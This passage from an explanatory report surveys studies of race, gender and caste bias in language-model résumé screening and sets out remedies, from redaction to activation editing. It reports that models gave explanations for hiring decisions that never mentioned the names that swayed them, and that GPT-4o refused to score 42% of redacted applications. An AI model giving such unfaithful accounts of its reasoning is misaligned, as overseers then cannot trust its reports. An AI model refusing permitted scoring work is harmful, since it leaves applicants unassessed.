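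| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | (−0.37) | (−0.03) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | (−0.40) | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | (−0.18) |
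| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5's racial gap is almost the same as the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. But those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5 advanced 91% of its candidates. It rejected roughly 10% of Black candidates and 8% of white ones. The only gap in the table large enough to fail the four-fifths rule is Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap. That model advanced about a quarter of candidates and favoured women by 5.80 points, which gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79.

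Changing the name reversed GPT-oss-120b's decision in 2,803 pairs, or nearly 12%, although the model advanced only 13% of candidates. The average difference between the white and Black names was still near zero because the reversals split almost evenly, with 1,382 favouring the white name and 1,421 the Black one. The model may have reacted to particular names rather than to race, or its answers may have varied for technical reasons. In the gender test, which used similar profiles, it advanced 45% of candidates, and the paper doesn't explain why this rate differed from the 13% in the race test.

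Gao, Jiang and Yan report that models that favour Black names also tend to favour women's names, and they think a single change in post-training may have caused both. The correlation is about 0.3 across the 13 models with figures for both preferences, but it falls slightly below zero when GPT-3.5 is excluded.

The evidence for a reversal between generations also relies on GPT-3.5, and other tests of that model got different results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports that JobFair, a 2024 test of ten models, found GPT-3.5 biased against men in every industry it covered. A 2023 experiment by Veldanda and colleagues, cited in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found no detectable racial or gender bias in a small number of models. Its résumés differed in experience and skills as well as names, so it could have missed a small effect. There is good evidence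 that many newer models don't favour white candidates or men in this kind of test, but much less evidence that older models generally did.

Post-training is still a plausible explanation for the newer models' behaviour, since Wang and colleagues found that it moved models towards women and Black candidates. Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that developers first overcorrected and then approached neutrality as their methods improved. They cite OpenAI's models, whose racial gap went from +2.12 in GPT-3.5 to −0.61 in GPT-4o-mini and −0.14 in GPT-5.4-mini. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black candidates.

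The researchers also switched off GPT-5.4-mini's hidden reasoning and told every model to answer in one word. An employer whose tool reasons first or writes an assessment might get different decisions.

### Black men, women and the first candidate listed

An and colleagues (2025) had five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. As they explain in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage, even when the qualifications were identical. A comparison by race alone would miss this pattern.

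Both results could be true of the same model. Suppose it advances 30% of white men, 29% of Black men, 32% of white women and 35% of Black women. Black candidates are one point ahead on average, although Black men are one point behind white men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compares candidates of the same gender but reports only the average for men and women together, so its results don't rule this out. Wilson and Caliskan, who tested embedding models instead of chat models, also found that Black men fared worst.

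The preference for women is more consistent. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. He showed each pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so a better CV couldn't explain the result. All 22 models chose women more often across 70 professions. Adding a line stating each candidate's gender strengthened the preference. Most models also tended to choose the candidate listed first.

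In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements to ask several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the interview. The advertisements came from India's national careers portal, according to The Register (2025). Most of the models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs, although a very similar question produced the opposite answer in other testing.

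Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time, while Gemma chose her 87.3% of the time. Both models date from 2024, so the year of release can't explain the difference. Llama 3.1 8B, which was also tested, slightly favoured women in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Forced choices exaggerate slight preferences, so the 1.4% rate doesn't mean that Ministral would reject almost every woman if it assessed full résumés one at a time.

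### Gaps that cancel out across occupations

A model can treat men and women equally on average while following stereotypes about particular jobs. *Automating inequality?*, a November 2026 study in the journal PNAS, tested six recent models for this pattern, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers varied the candidate's gender and had the models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, then score the candidates.

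According to Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026).

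The small difference in scores led to a larger gap in who was shortlisted. In a simulated first round of hiring for the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to make the shortlist.

Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School thinks the cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), he says AI mirrors the labour market and penalises whichever gender is in the minority. This could explain why some tests find no average gap, but it doesn't explain Rozado's results, because an AI that mirrored the labour market would favour men in many of the 70 professions.

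The pattern across occupations fits the stereotypes in web text, but an experiment on finished commercial models can't show whether the pattern came from that text or from post-training.

In a Mexican experiment, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had a language model score more than 14,000 invented CVs in six occupational categories, changing only the name and stated gender to compare men with women. CVs for traditionally masculine jobs such as truck driver scored higher when the applicant was presented as a man, while CVs for nursing and primary school teaching jobs scored higher when the applicant was presented as a woman.

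The French evidence is less clear. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on software developers, an occupation in which about 90% of the platform's freelancers have men's names. The researchers combined 10,800 invented profiles with 16 project descriptions and used European men's, European women's and Arabic men's names to signal gender and ethnicity. Names had very little effect on the average score, although a model that reproduced the occupation's gender imbalance would have scored women much lower. A lack of experience or of earlier work on the platform lowered scores most.

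Yet the model gave the same skills, experience and other signs of competence different weight depending on the freelancer's apparent gender and ethnicity. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a similar pattern in human employers, who rewarded a stronger résumé more when it had a white-sounding name.

### What models write about candidates

Many applicants now use a language model to write their résumé, so bias can enter before a hiring tool processes it. In *Automating inequality?*, the models described women more often than men as friendly and willing to help colleagues or take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a separate program to guess whether each résumé was for a woman or a man. Antipov reports that it was right 81% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time if half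 the résumés were for women.

The 81% figure describes résumés that a model wrote with little information about the candidate. The differences shrank when the researchers supplied details of the candidate's education and experience, as a real applicant would. The figure therefore doesn't show how easily software could identify a woman from a résumé she wrote herself.

The researchers also changed the stated gender on a finished résumé and found that the models scored the same text differently. The wording separately affected the scores, so a woman applying for a male-dominated job could lose points both for what the model wrote about her and for being a woman. Giving the models more detail about the candidate reduced the bias in their writing, but the bias in their scoring remained.

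A 2025 study in *Nature* connects résumés of this kind to images and text on the web. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan analysed 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, along with nine language models. Women appeared younger than men across 3,495 occupational and social categories, according to Walsh, writing for the University of California. Reese (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, says that the stereotypes about older women are inaccurate and that language models amplify them.

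The researchers also had ChatGPT write and rate résumés. It assumed that women were younger and less experienced than men, and it gave higher ratings to older male applicants. A résumé with a later graduation date and fewer years of work makes a woman look less qualified, even if the tool that reads it ignores her name.

Guilbeault finds it striking that the same bias appears in billions of words with no pictures of anyone. He told Stanford (2025) that this suggests the bias is "woven into the fabric" of how people categorise others. The study gives some of the best evidence that a distortion in web content also appears in a model's résumés, but it doesn't show that the web content caused it. The distortion in the résumés could also come from ChatGPT's extensive post-training, or from books and news articles, which may contain it too.

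Models also recommend lower pay for women. In *Automating inequality?*, when the prompt stated the candidate's gender, they suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference could reach about $186 in occupations with an especially large real pay gap. When only a first name signalled gender, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, while GPT-5.4 suggested more.

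*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found that language models advised women to ask for lower salaries than men. Stating that the candidate was a man raised the recommended salary by an average of $2,408 (95% confidence interval: $2,097 to $2,720). In a second experiment of 80,000 queries, where only names signaled gender, all four models recommended higher salaries for men, by 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations.

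No employer paid anyone less because of these recommendations, but a woman who follows such advice may ask for less than a man with the same record. A model that prefers women when it picks candidates could therefore still disadvantage them on pay, and an audit of shortlists wouldn't reveal it.

### Japan and India

Most of these tests used English and American names. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether the preference for women also appears in Japan, where women hold about 11% of management jobs. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert 60 anonymised résumés into the *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under 12 men's and 12 women's first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare.

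Women scored 0.162 points higher on average. The preference for women was strongest in GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was weaker in DeepSeek-V3 and too small to distinguish from chance in Llama 3.3 70B, although the paper describes the result as robust across all five models. The average comes from 2,976 pairs of scores, but the design should have produced 7,200, and the paper does not explain the difference.

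The preference for women didn't follow stereotypes about jobs. It was slightly larger for doctors than for nurses, and about the same for finance managers as for doctors. Women even scored 0.141 points higher for "Japanese workplace cultural fit". Hoffstedde and colleagues think the models apply a general preference for diversity instead of judging what a Japanese employer would want. That is plausible, but the résumés described American careers, so the models may not have treated the candidates as typical Japanese applicants.

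In India, a surname can suggest a person's caste, a hereditary social group. The constitution protects the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with a long history of exclusion. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight models on 210 résumés for 14 Indian jobs. They paired each résumé with 80 names, combining men's and women's first names with surnames that did or didn't suggest one of these groups. The type of surname had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting.

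Some individual scores still differed sharply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one weakened résumé for an orthopaedic surgeon 30 out of 100 under the name Rahul Damor, which suggests a protected group, and 70 under Rahul Tiwari, which doesn't. In another case, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored the candidate whose surname suggested a protected group 23 points higher. These examples show that a model can score the same résumé very differently because of a name, even if the differences average out over a whole group. They aren't evidence of caste bias, because Roy and colleagues picked them after seeing the results.

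When asked to invent names for workers in various occupations, the same models produced surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes only 7.6% to 11.3% of the time, though these groups make up about 29% of the population. Part of the shortfall may arise because many members of these groups don't have a distinctive surname or don't work in these occupations. The names were even more skewed by gender. The models gave women's names to less than 0.3% of the orthopaedic surgeons they invented but to more than 91% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists.

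A model can thus reproduce stereotypes when it writes about imaginary workers but show little bias when it compares a résumé with a job description. Earlier Indian research also had mixed results. Roy and colleagues cite one study in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, and another in which names had no significant effect on how interview transcripts were scored.

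### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between models, as with Ministral and Gemma, but the wording of the prompt also matters. Gao and Kreiss, cited by Hoffstedde and colleagues, found that minimal changes to a prompt often shifted or reversed gender bias. The result of a test with a single prompt may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

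The choice of occupations can also determine whether a test finds a bias for or against women. Suppose a model marks women down by 2.7% in male-dominated jobs and up by 2.7% in female-dominated ones. A test with three male-dominated jobs for every female-dominated one would find an average penalty of 1.35% for women. A test of the same model with the proportions reversed would find an advantage of 1.35%. The mix of jobs can't explain the Japanese results, though, because women had an advantage in all four jobs there.

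Results for race and gender also depend on how the test signals them. Törnberg found that models slightly favoured people with Black names but strongly marked down writers of African American English. In Rozado's experiment, stating a candidate's gender strengthened the preference for women. The difference in GPT-5.4's pay recommendations reversed when a name replaced an explicit statement. Auditors who use only names may miss a bias that other details trigger.

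Tests also differ in the output they require from the model, such as a score or a yes-or-no answer. When Roy and colleagues removed two required qualifications from a résumé, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored it lower for 13 of the 14 jobs but was no less likely to shortlist it for any of the 14. If removing two required qualifications doesn't change a yes-or-no answer, changing the name probably wouldn't either. A test that used only yes-or-no answers could therefore miss an effect of names on this model's scores.

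When models compare candidates side by side, the order of the candidates can also affect the choice. Most of the models Rozado tested tended to choose the first candidate, while all four that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger candidate more often when that person came second. An audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, which Roy and colleagues cite, found that ties and order preferences can matter as much as the demographic effects the audit was designed to measure.

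Few researchers check whether their test can detect bias, according to *Minimal But Conditional* (2026). One way is to instruct a model to favour men slightly and see whether the test detects it. A test that misses this bias can't show that another model is fair. Even a sensitive test may not predict how an employer's own tool behaves, because a bias that is absent under a simple prompt can appear under a more realistic one.

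## Ways to reduce the bias

Developers can change the text a model trains on, or edit the model afterwards. An employer that buys a finished tool usually controls only what goes into it, what it has to produce and how people use the result. Any remedy has to correct bias in both directions, because many recent models favour women and Black candidates, and a fix that only pushes decisions towards those groups would widen the gap in those models.

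### Filtering the training text

Toxicity filters delete pages that a word list or classifier flags as hateful or obscene. In the small models that Trhlik and colleagues trained, deleting toxic sentences lowered measured bias but slightly reduced language ability. These filters detect hostile wording, so they miss sentences that link engineering with men simply by mentioning an engineer and "his" colleagues.

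Filters also delete harmless text written by the people they are meant to protect. The word list used to filter the C4 dataset removed African American English far more often than White-aligned English. A model trained on less text in a dialect will probably handle it worse, and a hiring tool built on that model could misjudge applicants who use that dialect. These effects are inferred, because the evidence on dialect comes from training data and not from the models trained on it.

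*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites more direct evidence that filtering has drawbacks. In a 2023 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas.

Li and colleagues went further and asked whether toxic text could make a model easier to correct. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share directions in the space of activations. If toxic text is rare, the direction for toxicity may overlap with unrelated ones, and suppressing it damages those too. Li and colleagues measure the overlap as:

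entanglement of concept i = largest value of |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each **v** is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. A result of 0 means the direction is independent of all the others, and 1 means it points the same way as another one or exactly the opposite way.

To test the idea, they trained copies of a small OLMo model on the same C4 text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then steered the models by shifting some of their activations away from toxicity. These are toxicity scores out of 100 for the models' replies to a set of benign and hostile prompts about minority groups:

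| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, a model trained partly on 4chan posts was more toxic than one trained on C4, a filtered web dataset. With weak steering, however, the 4chan model was less toxic than the C4 model with strong steering, and it lost less of its language ability. Preference training also worked better on the 4chan model, leaving it with a toxicity score of 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the C4 model. The benefit began to shrink when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data.

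The experiment measured toxic wording, not hiring decisions, and the model had only about a billion parameters. A share of 10% is also far above any context-aware estimate of openly hateful pages in ordinary web corpora. The result shows that removing as much toxic text as possible isn't necessarily the safest choice if the developer plans to correct the model later, but it doesn't justify adding racist forums to a hiring tool's training data.

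### Swapping genders and rebalancing

Filters can't remove ordinary stereotypes, but developers can dilute them by adding text. In counterfactual data augmentation, a program copies every sentence that mentions a man or a woman and swaps the gender in the copy. In the invented corpus used earlier to explain PMI, "engineer" appeared with "he" in 300 sentences and with "she" in 50, which gave PMI scores of 1.58 and 0 bits. After the program adds the copies, "engineer" appears with each pronoun in 350 sentences and both scores are 0.99 bits, so the corpus no longer links engineers with one gender more than the other.

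Trhlik and colleagues found that training small models on the copies from the start clearly reduced bias. The method seems to do much less for a model that has already learned the associations. Xu and colleagues used it on GPT-2 after pretraining, and the model's stereotype score fell from 65.6% to 63.3% for gender and from 61.6% to 61.4% for race, where 50% is neutral. The two studies used different models and tests, so the timing may not be the only reason for the difference.

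Swapping words also produces nonsense, such as men giving birth or a king named Elizabeth. Swapping works poorly for race, which people more often signal through names, places and turns of phrase than through pairs of words like "he" and "she".

Rebalancing means training the model more often on some of its existing text and less often on the rest. A developer could repeat sentences about female engineers until they are as common as sentences about male ones. Rebalancing requires enough good text to repeat. A classifier identified African American Language in only 0.03% of FineWeb's documents, so raising its share to 3% would mean repeating each of those documents about a hundred times, including the ones the classifier had mislabelled.

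Cleaning web text may also be the wrong way to reduce the bias. Wang and colleagues found that base models showed little demographic preference in hiring and that post-training introduced most of it, so cleaner web text might not prevent it. The safety-related part of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data has only 110,295 examples, so rebalancing it would take far less work than rebalancing trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

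Wang and colleagues suspect that these examples disadvantage disabled candidates because fewer of them defend disabled people than defend women or Black people. In the final layer of the 32-billion-parameter version, post-training shifted the representations of gender and race towards hiring, by 0.267 and 0.440 on the researchers' scale, but shifted the representation of disability away from it by 0.083. A developer could test the explanation by adding examples about disability, retraining the model and repeating the hiring test. But the extra examples could replace the penalty with an advantage, like the advantages that post-training enlarged for women and Black candidates.

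### Removing names

An employer can remove names from résumés without the developer's help. Hoffstedde and colleagues used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a program that finds personal details in text, to replace the names on Japanese résumés with a placeholder. The program found every name, and women's advantage of 0.139 points fell by 0.135 points.

Removing the names was almost certain to close the gap, because the men's and women's résumés were otherwise identical. The experiment therefore shows that the names caused the gap, but not that redaction works when the rest of the résumé also gives clues to gender. GPT-4o also refused to assess 42% of the redacted applications, apparently because the placeholder set off its safety filter. An employer whose software treats a missing score as a low one would reject those applicants for no reason.

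In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added men's or women's names, titles and pronouns to 2,484 anonymised résumés, along with stereotyped descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They then had five models estimate a salary for each version. All five estimated higher salaries for the men on average, by 1% to 3%.

For 300 of the résumés, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and prompt, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. In those four, the name, title and pronouns explained between a third and three fifths of the gap, so deleting them would have left the rest. However, a language model supplied the descriptions and nobody checked them with human readers, so real résumés may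 differ less between men and women.

Other proxies remain after redaction. Chen and Xiao's models could usually identify an applicant's ethnic background from a few sentences about community work. An employer could delete those sentences, but they may describe real experience. Fluent Spanish, for example, hints at ethnicity but is also a qualification for some jobs.

Removing names is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and stops the tool from reacting to whether a name is common, rare or split into several tokens. Employers should also delete pronouns, courtesy titles, photographs and home addresses, which are rarely relevant to the job.

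### Telling the model not to discriminate

Hoffstedde and colleagues also instructed the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to guess gender from the name. Women's average advantage fell from 0.162 points to 0.137, a change that could easily be due to chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, the preference for women was statistically significant only with the instruction.

Earlier studies had found that instructions against bias worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025) suggest in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that results conflict because the earlier tests were too simple. They took 111 real résumés for information technology jobs, put Black, white, men's and women's names on them, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. They tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed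 statement of fair hiring principles. In this simple version of the test, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Although the prompt still included the instructions against bias, interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11, while GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

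The gaps stayed about as large when the researchers deleted every phrase in Meta's description of its culture that might have encouraged the models to favour minorities, such as "from all backgrounds". The cause of the gaps remains unclear.

Asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap with the Meta details, but the gap returned when the prompt also called for strict selection. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a test of 18 models on anonymised résumés, found that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias, although the effect varied by model. An employer can't assume that a tool is fairer because it gives reasons.

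The reasons a model gives for its hiring decisions don't reliably reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for references to race or gender, had GPT-4o check it too, and found none. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but never mentioned race or gender when explaining those decisions.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) come closest to replicating this part of Karvonen and Marks's study. They ran seven models on the same résumés and found unstated preferences for women or Black candidates in every model, ranging from 2.7 to 5.1 points. But in many other tests the models did cite race or gender. Some of those résumés contained openly gendered phrases, such as "male Director", that were obvious things to comment on. Models evidently can fail to mention what influenced them, but the complete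 silence that Karvonen and Marks observed isn't universal.

### Editing the model's activations

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove information about race and gender inside the model. They collected activations while the model processed invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, and then did the following at every layer, shown here for race:

1. Average the activations for white people, **r₊**, and for Black people, **r₋**.
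2. Find the direction that separates the two groups. Each number in the difference is divided by its usual amount of variation, **σ**, so that a few very large activations don't dominate. The result is then scaled to length 1:

   **d** = (**r₊** − **r₋**) / (**σ** + 0.0001)

   **u** = **d** / length of **d**

3. Find the neutral point halfway between the two groups along that direction:

   b = ½ (**r₊** · **u** + **r₋** · **u**)

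4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation **v** to the neutral point:

   **v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − b) **u**

If the white average is 4 along the race direction and the Black average is 2, the neutral point is 3. An activation at 3.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 2.1 moves up by 0.9, so both end at 3. Everything at right angles to that direction stays the same, which ideally includes what the model has read about the person's experience. The researchers subtract a similar term for gender.

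A simpler edit is to set the position to zero. This worked for two of the models, but the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers, probably because zero was far from any value they normally produce.

The edit reduced the gaps in all four open-weight models, usually to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5 points. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership of an alumni network. Without the edit, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had found the race direction using scenarios that did not include these colleges, so the models had probably inferred race from the college.

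Some models lost more general ability than others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Mistral Small lost only 0.1 points and Gemma 2 lost about half a point. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 lost 1.1 points, and the 12-billion-parameter version lost 3.7, dropping from about 73% to 69%.

In settings without bias, the edit changed the share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 points.

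This is the most promising remedy for a developer, partly because it works regardless of which group the model favours or which stage of training caused the preference. But a remaining gap of 2.5 points can still violate the four-fifths rule. If a selective employer advances 10% of one group and 7.5% of another, the impact ratio is only 0.75. The tests also left out detailed job descriptions and covered only Black and white candidates and men and women. The method requires access to the model's activations, which employers who use GPT or Claude through an online service don't have.

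No one seems to have published a replication of the edit. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias in two small models, but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. Karvonen and Marks tested their edit with several prompts and on material other than the text used to build it, so their result is stronger, but it comes from one study of four models.

### Other ways to edit a model

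A feature in a language model is a pattern of activation that tends to represent one concept. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off the features in Gemma 2 9B that contributed most to stereotyped answers. This reduced stereotypes linking race and gender to professions, and the model could still recognise which group a name suggested. However, the same method increased bias in questions about education, so an edit that works for one task needs testing on others.

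BiasEdit, the method that Xu and colleagues developed, changes some of the model's parameters permanently. It trains small networks to make the changes using two goals:

debiasing loss = KL(stereotype ‖ anti-stereotype) + KL(anti-stereotype ‖ stereotype)

retention loss = KL(nonsense before the edit ‖ nonsense after the edit)

KL divergence measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they are the same. The first goal is to make "girls tend to be more soft than boys" and "girls tend to be more determined than boys" equally likely. The second is to leave the probability of nonsense such as "girls tend to be more fish than boys" unchanged, to preserve the model's language ability.

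In Llama 3 8B, BiasEdit brought the gender score from 72.3% to 49.2% and the race score from 65.0% to 53.5%, both close to the neutral 50%. But the model became worse at telling sensible sentences from nonsense. In the gender examples, it had ranked the sensible sentence higher 95.8% of the time, and this fell by 13.4 points. Reducing one kind of bias can also make others worse, according to *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), which tested BiasEdit among other methods. A model that rates two sentences about girls as equally likely may still treat two accountants' résumés unequally, so an edited model needs a paired-résumé test.

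### Human review

Many employers rely on recruiters to catch a tool's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can do this by asking 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 jobs, including construction manager and housekeeper. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two were white men, and the other two were men from one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, which revealed a preference.

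Participants first chose without advice and then saw simulated AI recommendations with varying amounts of racial bias. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI advice | Recommendations favouring white men | Participants' chance of favouring white men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours white men | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly favours white men | 100% | 90% |
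| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly favours the other group | 0% | 9% |

People copied moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only a little. Even among those who rated the advice poor, seeing advice that strongly favoured the other group lowered their chance of favouring white men by about 45 percentage points.

The setting made it easy to follow the software's advice. The four main candidates were equally good, so following it never meant choosing someone worse, and most participants had little or no hiring experience. Professional recruiters might resist more when the tool recommends a weaker candidate. Still, Chekin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a commercial system, where recruiters nearly always agreed with the software's grades.

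Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone links racial groups with high or low status. Afterwards they seemed up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, and University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that employers could add such tests to their training. The evidence is weak, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, doesn't want to leave the problem to users and says the scientists who build these systems need to reduce the bias. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the same team argues that requiring a human in the loop is not enough.

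Evidence from a real recruitment platform is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters searching a CV database themselves, software matching candidates with jobs, and a combination of the two. It found that the recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the software's, and that more deliberation led to fairer results. One reason may be that recruiters who search for themselves form an opinion before they see the software's suggestions. But people can be biased too. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, employers responded positively to Black applicants 32% less often than to equally qualified white ones.

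Recruiters should record their own view of each applicant before they see the tool's score. They should also read some of the applications it rejected, since they can't tell from the shortlist who is missing from it. If the tool rejects 1,000 people and recruiters would interview 8 of a random sample of 100, it is probably turning away about 80 suitable candidates. Eight people are too few to compare by race or gender, but a few months of such samples may be enough.

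### Narrower criteria

A tool has more room to treat people differently when the question is vague. In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that were identical except for one sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other. A written limit on that ratio would have determined whether it was acceptable for both applicants.

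The equivalent in hiring is to ask whether someone has three years' payroll experience instead of whether they are a strong candidate. This should help, but it needs testing. In the Japanese experiment, the gap for "cultural fit", a very vague criterion, was no larger than the gap in the overall score. A precise criterion can also be unfair. For example, a rule against career breaks would exclude many women who had taken time off to look after children.

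Employers can also limit what they ask the tool to produce. In the study by Keita and colleagues, every model gave men higher salary estimates than women, while the recommended jobs leaned only slightly more towards management for men. An employer that needs only a shortlist has no reason to ask for salary estimates.

### Monitoring after launch

A tool that passed its tests can behave differently after the vendor updates the model or someone rewrites the prompt. The employer should repeat the paired test after every change, with enough résumés to detect a problem. If changing the name alters the decision in about 9% of pairs, the employer needs nearly 800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, and about 7,000 pairs for a 1-point gap.

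Paired tests cover only the traits that someone thought to test. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for other traits. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests details that might affect the decision. It then writes two versions of each application, one with more of a given detail and one with less, and the hiring model judges both. McNemar's test shows whether the decisions differ by more than chance would explain, using a threshold that gets stricter as the search covers more details.

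In the hiring test, the search found that the model QwQ-32B was 4 percentage points more likely to accept candidates with better Spanish, without giving that as a reason. The search needs only the tool's answers, so an employer or its auditor could run it on a closed model. But it discards any preference that the model openly cites, and an employer would want to know about those too.

Employers also need to monitor the tool's results for real applicants, whose résumés contain combinations of details that no tester would invent. To do this, they need to ask applicants for their race and gender, store the answers where the tool can't access them, and compare the selection rates of different groups separately for each position.

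### A procedure for employers

An employer that can't see inside the model or retrain it could proceed in this order:

1. Write down what the job requires and have the tool assess only those points. Switch off salary estimates, personality ratings and web searches that the decision doesn't need.
2. Ask the vendor which model and prompt the tool uses, and require notice in the contract before either changes.
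3. Prepare at least 800 pairs of résumés for candidates close to the cut-off. Use names in some pairs and subtler clues, such as colleges, clubs and wording, in others. Add pairs in which one candidate is clearly better, to check that the tool can judge résumés at all.
4. Submit them through the normal application form, with the real job advertisement, company description and cut-off. Do this before trying any remedy, so that there is a baseline for comparison.
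5. Remove names, pronouns, titles, photographs and addresses, then repeat the test with the subtler clues still in place. Check for applications that the tool refused to score.
6. Try an instruction against discrimination. If several wordings are in competition, test the winner again on new résumés, because one of them may have looked best by luck.
7. If a gap remains, try another model or vendor. A vendor that runs an open-weight model may be able to edit its activations. Until the gap closes, don't let the tool reject anyone. It can still check licences and other facts that a recruiter can verify.
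8. Before launch, decide how large a gap would make the employer suspend the tool, and name the person who can suspend it.
9. Have recruiters assess candidates before they see the scores, and give them a random sample of rejected applications every month.
10. Compare selection rates for each position as results come in, and repeat the paired test whenever the model, the prompt or the job changes.

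## Legal duties and liability

The law requires few of these steps. In the European Union, a duty to check training data for bias won't apply to hiring tools until December 2027. New York City requires employers to have their tools audited, but enforcement has been weak. The main American lawsuit over who is liable for biased results, *Mobley v. Workday*, hasn't reached trial.

### Who must examine the training data

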